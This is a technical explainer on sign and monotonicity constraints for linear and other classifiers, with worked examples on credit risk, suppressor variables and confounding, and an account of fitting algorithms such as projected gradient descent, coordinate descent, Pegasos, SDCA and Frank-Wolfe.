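# Sign and monotonicity constraints on learned classifiers: how they are enforced and what they cost in accuracy and robustness

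## What are sign and monotonicity constraints, and why impose them?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. A learning algorithm searches for the rule that best fits a record of past cases. Sign and monotonicity constraints restrict that search to rules that respect a relationship experts regard as settled, for example that more missed payments mean more credit risk, or that higher blood pressure means a higher risk of stroke. Statisticians have used constraints of this kind since at least the early 1970s, and versions for decision trees and neural networks date from the early 1990s.

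Algorithms that learn from data alone do not reliably find these relationships. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) used the records of 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan. They trained a model to predict default from marital status and the number of months each person was behind on the April bill. The model gave people five or six months behind a lower predicted risk than people two or three months behind. The training data included only 122 people with delays of three months or more. Their default rates varied erratically with the length of the delay, and the model reproduced this variation. When they trained the same kind of model under a monotonicity constraint, the predicted risk no longer fell as the delay grew.

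### Definitions

The simplest setting is a linear classifier. Each case has a list of features, the measured facts about it, written x₁ to xₚ. The classifier multiplies each feature by a number, the feature's coefficient, and adds the results to a constant:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

*Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) classifies a case as positive or negative according to the sign of its score. Logistic regression, a traditional method in credit scoring, converts the same score into a probability using an S-shaped curve. That curve always rises, so a feature that raises the score also raises the probability.

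A sign constraint requires a feature's coefficient to be at least zero, or at most zero. In *Sign-Constrained Regularized Loss Minimization*, Kato, Kobayashi and Sano (2017) divide features into three groups, coded +1 if the coefficient must satisfy w ≥ 0, −1 if it must satisfy w ≤ 0, and 0 if it is left free. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, a benchmark of credit models, likewise uses +1 for features that should raise the predicted risk of default, such as the ratio of debt to income, and −1 for features that should lower it, such as the FICO score, a widely used American credit rating. A feature's direction is the sign, increasing or decreasing, that domain knowledge assigns to its effect. A coefficient of zero satisfies the constraint in either direction, so a constrained feature can always drop out of the model. A constraint is binding if the unconstrained fit would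 violate it, so that imposing it changes the fitted model.

Many models have no single coefficient per feature whose sign could be constrained. A decision tree can split on the same feature in several places, and a neural network passes it through layers of arithmetic. Modellers therefore constrain the output of these models instead. A monotonicity constraint requires that the output never fall (or never rise) when one feature rises and all others stay fixed. *Talking Trees* (2025), a paper on building decision trees, defines a model f as monotonically non-decreasing in feature i if f(x) ≤ f(x′) for any two cases x and x′ that have xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and agree on every other feature. The paper also describes a practical check, which moves the constrained feature from its minimum to its maximum in each test case, holds the other features at their original values, and looks for any change in the prediction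 in the wrong direction. A model can pass this check and still violate the constraint at a combination of values absent from the test cases. For smooth models, being non-decreasing in a feature is equivalent to the slope of f with respect to that feature never being negative.

In a linear model with untransformed features, sign and monotonicity constraints are equivalent. Raising xⱼ by d changes the score by wⱼd, whatever values the other features take, so the score never falls as xⱼ rises if and only if wⱼ ≥ 0.

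Sign and monotonicity constraints differ once a feature enters the model more than once. *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005), a catalogue of forty ways in which economists obtain unexpected signs, gives an example with an interaction, a term that multiplies two features. A regression predicts exam scores from students' grade point average (GPA) and from GPA multiplied by the share of classes attended. The coefficient on GPA alone is negative, but the effect of one more point of GPA is that coefficient plus the interaction coefficient times attendance, and this sum is positive for the vast majority of students. A sign constraint on the GPA coefficient would restrict the effect of GPA only for a student who never attends. A monotonicity constraint would apply to the whole sum at every level of attendance. It would still rule out this fit, but only because the sum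 is negative at very low attendance, where there are few students.

Adding a squared term can produce the same effect. Kennedy cites a regression of house prices on the number of rooms and its square, with a negative coefficient on rooms and a positive one on the square. The fitted price falls with extra rooms in very small houses and rises afterwards, but the sample contained few or no houses in the range where it falls.

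When a model uses thresholds to split a feature into bands, it can fail to be monotone even if every coefficient has the expected sign. Suppose a scoring rule adds 3 points of risk for one or two missed payments and 1 point for three or more. Both coefficients are positive, yet the risk score falls by 2 points when a borrower misses a third payment. If the modeller instead defines the features as "at least one missed payment" and "at least three", each coefficient is the change in risk from the band below, and sign constraints on the coefficients are again equivalent to monotonicity.

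Additive models lie between linear models and black boxes. They replace each term wⱼxⱼ of a linear model with a curve fⱼ(xⱼ) and add up the curves. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, state that an additive model is monotone in a feature when the slope of that feature's curve is at least zero everywhere. The model that Wang and Gupta trained on the Taiwanese data is additive.

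### What "all other features fixed" means

Both constraints concern a comparison between two cases that differ in only one feature. A correlation in the data is different, because people with more of one thing usually have more or less of many others as well. Kennedy gives two examples from pricing. In a study of yearling racehorses at auction, the price rose with the prize money the mother had won and fell with the number of races she had won. The negative effect of wins makes sense with the prize money held fixed, because a mare that needed more wins to earn the same sum was winning races with smaller prizes. It would be absurd as a plain correlation. Similarly, a regression of house prices on floor area, bathrooms, bedrooms and the presence of a family room can give the family room a negative coefficient, because with the floor area fixed, a family room has to take its space from other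 rooms.

Constraining a feature's coefficient to be positive requires believing that the feature raises risk among cases that match on every other feature in the model. Being sure that the feature goes along with higher risk overall is not enough. The sensible direction for a feature can therefore change when the modeller adds or removes another one.

Wang and Gupta prove that a model can be monotone in a feature and still give lower average scores to cases with more of it. In their example, a national agency funds schools using a rule that favours the poorer of any two schools that are otherwise alike. Richer schools could still receive funding more often overall, because they differ in other features the rule uses. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

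### Four measures of performance

Training error is the share of cases the classifier gets wrong among those used to fit it. Test error is the share it gets wrong among cases held out of the fitting. Koklev, for instance, holds out 30 per cent of the cases in four of his five datasets. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, and lower values are better.

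### Why learned signs contradict expert knowledge

An unexpected sign has several possible causes, and the right response depends on the cause. Constraining the sign corrects a mistake in some cases and discards information in others.

The simplest reason a coefficient gets the wrong sign is a small sample. Estimates vary around the true coefficient from sample to sample, and the standard error measures how widely. If the true coefficient is one standard error above zero, about one sample in six gives a negative estimate, and at two standard errors about one in forty-four does. Kato and colleagues present sign constraints mainly as a remedy for such chance errors when there are few cases. The risk depends on the number of cases in the relevant region, not the size of the whole dataset. The Taiwanese records were plentiful overall and sparse only for people several months behind.

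Ustun and Rudin observe that the coefficient signs in many linear models conflict with the views of domain experts, and they single out correlated features as the cause. For example, suppose a model predicts loan default from the number of late payments over a borrower's whole history and the number in the past year. All three variables are standardised (rescaled to have mean zero and variance one). The first feature correlates 0.3 with default, the second correlates 0.5, and the two features correlate 0.8 with each other. An expert would expect default to become more likely as either feature increases.

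Least squares, the method that minimises the sum of squared errors, chooses coefficients b₁ and b₂ so that the remaining error is uncorrelated with each feature. This gives two equations:

b₁ + 0.8b₂ = 0.3

0.8b₁ + b₂ = 0.5

The solution is b₁ = (0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.1 / 0.36, or about −0.28, and b₂ = (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.3) / 0.36, or about 0.72. The explained variance, the share of the outcome's variation the fit accounts for, is 0.3b₁ + 0.5b₂ = 0.278. The first feature's coefficient is negative even though the feature is positively correlated with the outcome.

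The numerator of b₁ is negative because the first feature's correlation with the outcome is only 0.3, less than the 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 expected from its overlap with the second feature alone. So among cases with the same value of the second feature, those with a higher value of the first tend to have a lower outcome.

Now forbid negative coefficients. The constraint on the first feature binds, b₁ becomes zero, and b₂ settles at 0.5, the value it would have had if the first feature had never been in the data. The explained variance drops to 0.25. (Simply deleting the negative coefficient and leaving b₂ at 0.72 would be worse, at about 0.20, because 0.72 was the right value only in company with −0.28.) How much the constraint costs depends on how closely the features go together. The following figures keep the correlations with the outcome at 0.3 and 0.5 and vary only the correlation between the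 features:

| Correlation between features | b₁, unconstrained | b₂, unconstrained | Explained variance, unconstrained | Explained variance, no negatives allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | −0.28 | 0.72 | 0.278 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | −0.79 | 1.21 | 0.368 | 0.250 |

Up to a correlation of 0.6 the constraint is idle. Beyond that it binds, and its cost grows quickly.

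The negative coefficient in this example is the correct least-squares result, because it helps predict the outcome best from both features together. It may also have a sensible meaning. Of two borrowers with equally many late payments in the past year, the one with more over a lifetime has probably been borrowing for longer, and a long credit history might well go with lower risk. The lifetime count would then be a proxy for the length of the credit history, which nobody recorded.

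Statisticians call a feature a suppressor if it improves predictions by cancelling irrelevant variation in another feature. The simplest case appears in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). One feature is the signal of interest plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. Subtracting gives x₁ − x₂ = s, so the weights 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly, even though x₂ alone can't predict s. If a constraint forbids a negative weight on x₂, and the signal and disturbance are independent and have equal variance, the best remaining model explains only half of the signal's variance.

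*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical version. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and baseline blood pressure changes with age. A good model then has to correct each reading for the patient's age, and it uses age only for this correction. If the baseline rises with age, the coefficient for age is negative. If a clinician requires that coefficient to be non-negative because they expect age to raise the risk of most diseases, the model can no longer make the correction.

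*Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression* (Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2025) measures the loss in a simulation. Its method, uniLasso, requires each coefficient in a joint model to be zero or to have the same sign as when its feature is the only predictor. The simulation was designed to disadvantage uniLasso. The outcome equals x₁ − 0.5x₂ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, x₂ is x₁ plus independent variation, and 18 further features are irrelevant. With 100 observations, uniLasso had about twice the squared test error of the same kind of model without the sign rule. This agrees with a hand calculation, in which the noise contributes an irreducible variance of 0.25 and a model without a negative coefficient on x₂ leaves another 0.25 unexplained. The paper describes x₂ as positively related to the outcome on its own, but under its stated numbers that relation is exactly zero, so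 x₂ is a suppressor in the strict sense.

A negative coefficient in real data can also be noise, because correlation between features makes the estimates less certain. In the two-feature example, the correlation of 0.8 makes the standard error of each coefficient about 1.7 times what it would be with uncorrelated features and the same residual error. With 100 cases, as in a small hospital study, the standard error of b₁ is about 0.14, so an estimate of −0.28 is barely distinguishable from zero. With 10,000 cases, as in a bank's portfolio, the standard error falls to about 0.014 and the sign is clear.

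Sign reversals of this kind are easy to find. *Integer constraints for enhancing interpretability in linear regression* (Carrizosa, Olivares-Nadal and Ramírez-Cobo, 2020) discusses a widely used dataset of 442 diabetes patients, with age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements as features. Two of the blood measurements have a correlation of 0.89 with each other but receive coefficients of opposite sign. The lasso fits a model by minimising training error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and increasing the weight of that penalty reverses the sign of another blood measurement's coefficient. Whether that substance appears to go with better or worse outcomes therefore depends on the weight chosen.

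The reversals persist in large samples. In *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data*, Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues (2025) fitted lasso models to the genetic data of 336,442 people in the UK Biobank, a British research database. They counted the genetic variants that had one sign when used alone and the opposite sign in the joint model. These made up 6,698 of 55,038 coefficients (12 per cent) for height, 103 of 33,076 for body mass index, 2 of 2,615 for coronary heart disease and 2 of 5,556 for asthma. Richland and colleagues attribute the low counts for the two diseases to the smaller size of those models. Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because the model for body mass index has more than half as many coefficients as the one for height but about a sixty-fifth as many reversals.

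Franses and Heij (2002), in *Estimated Parameters Do Not Get the "Wrong Sign" Due To Collinearity*, argue that correlation among the features in a model does not cause wrong signs and that dropping one of those features is not a valid cure. They attribute wrong signs to correlation between features in the model and relevant ones left out of it, so a modeller who finds a wrong sign should question the model rather than the data. Their disagreement with Kennedy, who lists both causes, is partly about words. If the model contains everything relevant, correlation among its features does not bias the estimates, but it does increase their variance, which makes an accidental wrong sign more likely in any one sample. In the two-feature example, the negative coefficient is "wrong" only by comparison with the feature's simple correlation.

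Suppose the outcome depends on x₁ with coefficient β₁ and on x₂ with coefficient β₂, but the modeller leaves out x₂. The coefficient on x₁ then converges to β₁ + β₂k, where k is the amount by which x₂ tends to rise when x₁ rises by one. If β₂k is large enough and opposite in sign to β₁, the coefficient reverses. Kennedy's example is a survey that asked women whether they smoked and traced them twenty years later. The smokers were more likely to be alive, but they were also mostly younger, and their apparent advantage disappeared once the analysis included age. When a missing factor influences both the feature and the outcome, the distortion is called confounding. A larger sample doesn't reduce it and only makes the estimate of the distorted value more precise.

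Selective treatment is a form of confounding that matters particularly in medicine and social policy, where the people at highest risk are often the ones who get help. Kennedy cites a study of an American welfare programme for families with children, in which babies of participating mothers had lower birth weights, possibly because mothers who expected a difficult birth were more likely to enrol. Police numbers can correlate with crime in the same way, since cities with more crime hire more officers. In hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma can appear to be at lower risk because doctors treat them more aggressively. A model trained on such records may predict well as long as the treatment policy stays the same, but be dangerous to use for deciding whom to treat.

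The last cause is underspecification, where many models that behave differently fit the data equally well. The learning algorithm returns one of them, and nothing in the data favours the one that agrees with experts. Wang and Gupta trained four models on the records of American law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from two features, undergraduate GPA and law school admission test score. Their test accuracies were between 94.80 and 94.97 per cent. Yet for students with an admission score of 15, the neural network rated a GPA of 2.7 above a GPA of 3.5, and a boosted-tree model also lowered some students' ratings for better marks. An additive model with monotonicity constraints never did so, and it had the highest accuracy of the four, though the difference was too small to be meaningful. Even with 19,064 training students and only two features, some combinations of values were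 rare, as in the Taiwanese data.

With hundreds of features, many more models can predict about equally well. Chatterjee and colleagues report on a cancer study with 559 protein markers and 81 patients. An ordinary lasso picked 12 markers and made 4 errors on 30 test samples, but two of its coefficients had the opposite sign to the one the marker had alone. UniLasso, which prevents such reversals, picked 9 markers and made 3 errors. Only two markers appeared in both models. They argue that when many models predict about equally well, little is lost by insisting on one whose signs people can make sense of. This argument is weaker when there are few features and many cases, because there may be no equally good model to choose instead.

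### Why practitioners impose the constraints

One reason to impose these constraints is to make better use of scarce data. Kato and colleagues complain that analysts typically discard existing knowledge of a subject at the statistical stage and run the tool as a black box. Specialists can usually supply the direction of a feature's effect without any training in statistics, and even this modest knowledge rules out many models that fit the sample by accident. With ten features and a known direction for each, only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of positive and negative signs remains.

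Another reason is acceptance, since Ustun and Rudin expect people to find a model easier to believe when its signs match their existing beliefs. Lenders also have to explain refusals to customers. Koklev points to European data protection law, which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. If a lender gives a high debt-to-income ratio as the reason for a refusal, a monotonicity constraint on that ratio at least guarantees that a lower one, all else equal, would not have raised the predicted risk.

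In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) list several rules of thumb that people apply to loan decisions. One is that a higher income should, all else equal, improve a person's chance of getting the loan. They caution that a violation doesn't prove that an applicant's refusal was a mistake. Even if the rule is right for the case in question, a violation shows only that the model's probabilities are off somewhere near the applicant.

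A more practical reason to impose constraints is to resist manipulation. Under the unconstrained model from the Taiwanese data, a person two or three months behind on a bill could have lowered their predicted risk by staying behind until the fifth month. Chen and Ye construct a subtler example with two features, the number of payments between 30 and 59 days late and the number more than 60 days late. The predicted risk rises with each feature, so the model satisfies both monotonicity constraints, but it predicts a default probability of 0.5 for a borrower with one late payment of each kind and 0.4 for a borrower with two payments more than 60 days late. The first borrower can therefore lower their predicted risk by waiting another month to pay. If borrowers learn to do this, future data will no longer contain the combination that would expose the flaw. Chen and Ye therefore add constraints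 between pairs of features, which require a more serious lapse to raise the risk at least as much as a milder one.

Finally, a constraint can express a norm instead of a belief about the world. Wang and Gupta want models that do not penalise people for good attributes and that favour the less fortunate when other things are equal, whatever pattern the historical data contain. In their example, a model scores job applicants by years of experience and is trained on past ratings that discriminated against older candidates. The best-fitting curve turns downward for the most experienced applicants, and a monotonicity constraint prevents that. They acknowledge that the constraint may reduce measured accuracy, because the test data contain the same discrimination.

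## How are sign constraints built into linear and penalised models?

Fitting a linear model is a minimisation problem. The learning algorithm looks for the coefficients with the smallest training error. In a penalised model it also pays a charge on the size or number of the coefficients, which discourages it from fitting accidents of the sample. A sign constraint leaves this objective as it is and narrows the set of coefficients the algorithm may choose from:

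minimise (1/n) Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w₀ + w₁xᵢ₁ + … + wₚxᵢₚ) + λ × penalty(w)

subject to cⱼwⱼ ≥ 0 for every feature j

Here n is the number of cases, yᵢ is the outcome of case i, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The direction code cⱼ is again +1, −1 or, for a free coefficient, 0. Kato and colleagues use half the sum of squared coefficients as the penalty. With this penalty, squared error gives ridge regression, the logistic loss gives penalised logistic regression, and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yᵢ × score) with outcomes coded as +1 and −1, gives the support vector machine. The hinge loss is zero for a case on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in size, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

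A fitting algorithm only needs to handle coefficients constrained to be at least zero, because the modeller can convert an "at most zero" constraint into this form by multiplying the feature by −1 before fitting. Since wⱼxⱼ = (−wⱼ)(−xⱼ), the predictions stay the same, and the new coefficient must be at least zero. For example, a credit score that should lower the risk of default becomes "minus the credit score", which should raise it. Tajima, Henmi and colleagues (2021) prepare their data this way in *Learning Sign-Constrained Support Vector Machines*, so their algorithms deal only with non-negative and unconstrained coefficients.

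Adding sign constraints to a convex problem leaves it convex. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The losses above are convex, and so are the usual penalties on the size of the coefficients, but a penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients is not. A set is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members. The permitted coefficients form a convex set because any weighted average of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. When both the function being minimised and the permitted set are convex, if no small permitted step improves the fit, no other permitted coefficients fit better.

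### Why a binding constraint removes the feature

Suppose every constraint is wⱼ ≥ 0, and let gⱼ be the slope of the objective with respect to wⱼ at the solution. If wⱼ is positive, gⱼ must be zero, because otherwise a small change in wⱼ would lower the objective. If wⱼ is zero, it can only increase, so gⱼ must be at least zero. A strictly positive gⱼ means that a smaller coefficient would lower the objective and only the constraint prevents it, which can happen only when wⱼ = 0. A coefficient that would turn negative without its constraint is therefore exactly zero, and the feature drops out.

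These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, and in a convex problem any coefficients that satisfy them are optimal. *Exact Post Model Selection Inference for Marginal Screening* (2014) applies them to non-negative least squares, the version with squared error and no penalty. Once the modeller knows which features have positive coefficients, ordinary least squares on those features gives the values. The paper also derives exact significance tests for these coefficients, because the usual tests do not account for the same data being used to select the features.

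When a sign constraint sets one coefficient to zero, the others adjust. *Estimating Linear Mixed Effects Models with Truncated Normally Distributed Random Effects* (2020) gives an example in which two coefficients with true values close to zero were estimated at −0.026 and 0.109 in a small sample. With both constrained to be non-negative, the estimates were 0.000 and 0.093. The objective rose only from 13.340 to 13.366, so the two solutions fit the data almost equally well.

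A sign constraint limits what the model can fit, so it can sometimes replace a penalty. *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (Slawski and Hein, 2012) shows that non-negativity constraints can be about as effective as a penalty when the features meet certain conditions.

### Step, then clip

Lawson and Hanson's active-set method, a basic algorithm for non-negative least squares, searches directly for the features that keep a positive coefficient. It starts with all coefficients at zero, adds the feature that would reduce the error most steeply, and solves ordinary least squares on the features added so far. If a coefficient comes out negative, the algorithm steps back to where the first coefficient reaches zero, removes that feature and solves again. It stops when no excluded feature could improve the fit with a positive coefficient. The method relies on squared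 error, so it does not carry over to the support vector machine or logistic regression.

Projected gradient descent works for any smooth convex loss. Each round has two steps:

1. Move all coefficients a short distance in the direction that lowers the objective fastest: w ← w − η × gradient, where η is the step size.
2. Set every constrained coefficient that has become negative to zero: wⱼ ← max(0, wⱼ).

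The second step, clipping, is a projection, which moves the coefficients to the nearest permitted point. It can treat each coefficient separately because each constraint involves only one. The permitted set is convex, so projecting onto it never increases the distance to any point inside it, including the best permitted solution. Clipping therefore doesn't undo the progress of the first step.

Clipping coefficients during fitting is different from clipping them afterwards. *Human Guided Linear Regression with Feature-Level Constraints* (Gress and Davidson, 2018) compares the two for ridge regression. Clipping a finished fit changes only the coefficients with the wrong sign, whereas the constrained solution equals the ridge solution plus a shift that can change all of them. Projected gradient descent builds up this shift gradually, because each new gradient is computed from the clipped values.

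### Coordinate descent for the lasso

Coordinate descent changes one coefficient at a time and holds the others fixed. Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007), in *Pathwise coordinate optimization*, showed that this simple method competes well with more elaborate algorithms for the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Let zⱼ be the average product of feature j, standardised, with the part of the outcome that the other features leave unexplained. Without a penalty, zⱼ would be the best new value for wⱼ. The penalty pulls it towards zero by λ, and sets it to zero if it is closer than that:

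wⱼ ← sign(zⱼ) × max(0, |zⱼ| − λ)

If wⱼ must be non-negative, its absolute value is the coefficient itself, and the update becomes simpler:

wⱼ ← max(0, zⱼ − λ)

Clipping gives the exact constrained minimum here because the objective is a convex function of the single free coefficient. If its lowest point is below zero, the function rises for all positive values, so zero is the best permitted value.

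The two features that measure late payments can serve as an example. Their correlations with default were 0.3 and 0.5, and their correlation with each other was 0.8. Let λ be 0.05 and start both coefficients at zero. Then z₁ = 0.3 − 0.8w₂ and z₂ = 0.5 − 0.8w₁, and the updates run as follows:

| Update | z | New value, ordinary lasso | New value, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
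| w₂ | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| w₁ | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| w₂ | 0.460 | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| w₁ | −0.028 | 0 | 0 |
| w₂ | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| w₁ | −0.060 | −0.010 | 0 |

In the last row, z₁ is −0.06. The ordinary lasso moves it 0.05 towards zero and keeps −0.01, while the clipped update computes −0.06 − 0.05 = −0.11 and replaces it with zero. The constrained algorithm has then converged, with coefficients of 0 and 0.45. The ordinary lasso continues iterating and converges to about −0.03 and 0.47. For any λ above about 0.056, the ordinary lasso would also leave out the first feature, so the constraint would have no effect.

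Changing one coefficient at a time can stop short of the best solution. Friedman and colleagues cite a theorem by Paul Tseng that guarantees the method will reach it when the objective is a smooth convex function plus a separate convex term for each coefficient. Sign constraints meet this condition because each applies to a single coefficient, but terms that link coefficients do not. In an example from Friedman and colleagues that penalises differences between neighbouring coefficients, two coefficients stuck at −0.69 although the best value for both was −1.05, because moving either one alone did not improve the objective. Constraints between pairs of features, such as those of Chen and Ye, can cause the same problem.

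Most practitioners do not need to program sign constraints themselves. The R package glmnet, which fits penalised linear and logistic models by coordinate descent, has accepted upper and lower limits on each coefficient since 2013. Setting a lower limit of zero makes a coefficient non-negative. The lower limit can't be above zero, so these limits cannot force a feature into the model. Lee's *Sign Constrained Lasso with R code* gives a short program that converts a list of expected signs into these limits.

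### Faster methods for large datasets

A full gradient step uses every case and every feature, so its computation time is proportional to n × d, where n is the number of cases and d is the number of features. Kato and colleagues adapted two faster algorithms by adding the clipping step, which they call sign correction.

The first is Pegasos, a method for support vector machines. In round t, the sign-constrained version

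1. draws k cases at random,
2. computes the gradient from those cases alone and takes a step of size 1/(λt),
3. sets coefficients with the wrong sign to zero, and
4. shrinks all coefficients by a common factor if their overall length exceeds √(r/λ), where r bounds the average loss of a model with all coefficients at zero (r is 1 for the hinge loss).

The final model is the average over all rounds. One round takes about k × d operations, regardless of the number of cases. Kato and colleagues prove that after T rounds the expected excess of the objective over its minimum is at most a constant times (1 + log T)/(λT). This is the same bound as for Pegasos without constraints.

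The second algorithm is based on stochastic dual coordinate ascent (SDCA). It works on the dual problem, which has one unknown αᵢ per training case instead of one per feature. To get the coefficients, it adds up the cases, each multiplied by its αᵢ, divides by λn, and sets any entries with the wrong sign to zero. Each round picks one case at random, improves its αᵢ, and updates the sum, which takes about d operations for the hinge loss. SDCA keeps the unclipped sum and clips only a copy, whereas Pegasos carries the clipped coefficients into the next round. SDCA also needs no step size. With a smooth loss, such as the logistic, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. On two of three public datasets, the largest with 581,012 cases, SDCA approached the minimum faster than the modified Pegasos.

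Tajima and colleagues concentrate on the support vector machine. Their first method is projected gradient descent with the Pegasos step size, but it uses all cases in every round. They state that sign constraints invalidate the limit on the length of the coefficients in the original Pegasos analysis, so they use a limit √2 times as large, which can double the upper bound on the number of rounds. The larger limit seems unnecessary. The original limit holds as long as the best solution can be multiplied by any positive number without leaving the permitted set, and such scaling never changes a sign.

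Neither version of Pegasos has a clear stopping rule. The minimum of the objective is unknown, so the user can't tell how far away the current solution is. Tajima and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which applies the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to the dual problem. Here each αᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and each round has two steps:

1. Choose a target for every case: 1 if the current model misclassifies it or classifies it correctly by less than the required margin, and 0 otherwise.
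2. Move all αᵢ towards their targets by the same fraction, choosing the fraction that raises the dual objective most.

The first step maximises a straight-line approximation of the dual objective. A general-purpose solver would need on the order of n³ operations, but the rule above needs only n × d. In the second step, the dual objective is made up of parabolas that join where a coefficient reaches zero and clipping starts or stops. The algorithm sorts these joins and finds the maximum exactly, again in about n × d operations if there are no more features than cases.

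The dual objective never exceeds the minimum of the original objective. The gap between the current model's objective and the dual objective therefore limits how far that model's objective can be from the minimum, and the user can stop when the gap is small enough. Tajima and colleagues tested both methods on 15,396 computer science papers, using the words in their titles as features. Projected gradient descent was ahead after about ten rounds, but Frank-Wolfe was ahead after fifteen. For the largest λ they tried, the theory guarantees that the dual objective is within 0.01 of its maximum only after about 300 million rounds, but in the experiment the gap approached zero in runs of 100 rounds.

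| Method | Cases used per round | Operations per round |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | all n | n × d |
| Coordinate descent, one pass over the features | all n | n × d |
| Sign-constrained Pegasos | k, drawn at random | k × d |
| Sign-constrained SDCA, hinge loss | 1, drawn at random | d |
| Frank-Wolfe on the dual | all n | n × d |

### Dropping features instead

Many modellers fit an unconstrained model, delete the features with unexpected signs and fit again. If only one feature has the wrong sign, this gives the same answer as the constraint, provided the second fit has no new wrong signs. If several do, it can delete features that the constrained model would keep. A coefficient with the wrong sign in the unconstrained fit doesn't always become zero under the constraint, although Lee writes that it does.

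Take three standardised features that should all have positive coefficients. Their correlations with the outcome are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. The third feature correlates 0.5 with the first and 0.6 with the second, and the first two are uncorrelated. The possible fits are:

| Method | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained least squares | −0.07 | −0.35 | 0.74 | 0.316 |
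| Delete both negative features and refit | – | – | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Non-negative least squares | 0.07 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.253 |

The first coefficient was negative only because the second feature was in the model. Without that feature, the first coefficient is positive and its constraint does not bind. Deleting one feature at a time, starting with the one whose coefficient is most negative, would have found the right answer here. This procedure can fail in larger problems because it never reconsiders a deleted feature. It also lacks the check on the result that the optimality conditions provide.

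### Soft constraints

A hard constraint holds however strongly the data contradict it, so Gress and Davidson point out that the model can perform arbitrarily badly if the expert has the sign wrong. Ideally, they would let the algorithm ignore a limited number of constraints, but choosing which ones is a hard combinatorial problem. Their convex substitute lets each coefficient cross zero but limits the total amount by which the coefficients do so. Setting that limit to zero restores the hard constraints.

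In the late-payments example without a penalty, a budget of 0.1 gives coefficients of −0.1 and 0.58, between the unconstrained fit (−0.28 and 0.72) and the constrained one (0 and 0.5). The explained variance, 0.266, is also between those of the two fits. The first coefficient still has the wrong sign, so the modeller has given up the guarantee in exchange for protection in case the expert is wrong about the sign. The budget is in the same units as the coefficients, so it makes sense only if the features are on comparable scales.

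Another option is to add a penalty for violations to the objective. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the violation, a large enough weight gives exactly the same result as a hard constraint. In the late-payments example, with half the mean squared error as the objective, the slope at w₁ = 0 is 0.1, so a penalty of more than 0.1 per unit keeps the coefficient at zero, and a lower one lets it turn negative. A penalty on the square of the violation is negligible near zero, so it shrinks the negative coefficient but never removes it.

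### Priors on one side of zero

Bayesian statisticians express knowledge about a coefficient as a prior, a probability distribution that they update with data to get a posterior. A sign constraint becomes a prior that gives no probability to values on the wrong side of zero. The simplest choice is a normal distribution truncated at zero. *Mass-shifting phenomenon of truncated multivariate normal priors* (2020) notes that, in a regression with normal errors, this prior gives a posterior that is also a truncated normal distribution.

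This approach doesn't usually remove features. With 100 cases, the first coefficient in the late-payments example has an estimate of −0.28 and a standard error of 0.14. A flat prior on non-negative values keeps only the part of the corresponding bell curve above zero. The most probable value is then zero, but the posterior mean is about 0.05, so a modeller who reports the mean keeps the feature with a small positive coefficient.

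Other priors pull coefficients harder towards zero. *Locally Adaptive Bayesian Isotonic Regression using Half Shrinkage Priors* (2022) compares three one-sided priors for the steps of a curve that can only rise. The half-normal is the cut-off bell curve, and the half-Laplace is an exponential distribution whose most probable coefficients are those of the non-negative lasso. The half-horseshoe has a spike at zero and a heavier tail, so it flattens small steps and barely changes large ones. *ebnm* (2021), a software package for estimating many averages from noisy measurements, offers a prior that mixes an exponential distribution with some probability of exactly zero, which allows the model to drop a feature.

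A prior can also express doubt about the sign. *Domain Knowledge Uncertainty and Probabilistic Parameter Constraints* (2012) attaches a degree of confidence to each constraint. Suppose an expert is 90 per cent sure that the first late-payments coefficient is positive, and the prior is otherwise flat. With 100 cases, the data alone would give a positive sign a probability of about 2 per cent, and the expert's opinion raises this to about 17 per cent. With 10,000 cases and the same estimate, the standard error is a tenth as large, so the opinion makes practically no difference. A hard constraint would force the coefficient to zero in both cases.

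### Taking the signs from the data

Some methods impose signs without expert input. They can make a model more stable and easier to read, but they add no outside knowledge, and bias in the data can also affect the signs.

An early example is Leo Breiman's non-negative garrote of 1995. It multiplies each ordinary least-squares coefficient by a non-negative factor and penalises the sum of the factors, so a feature can drop out but cannot change sign. Because the signs come from the joint fit, the garrote preserves any reversals caused by correlated features. Its original form also needs at least as many cases as features.

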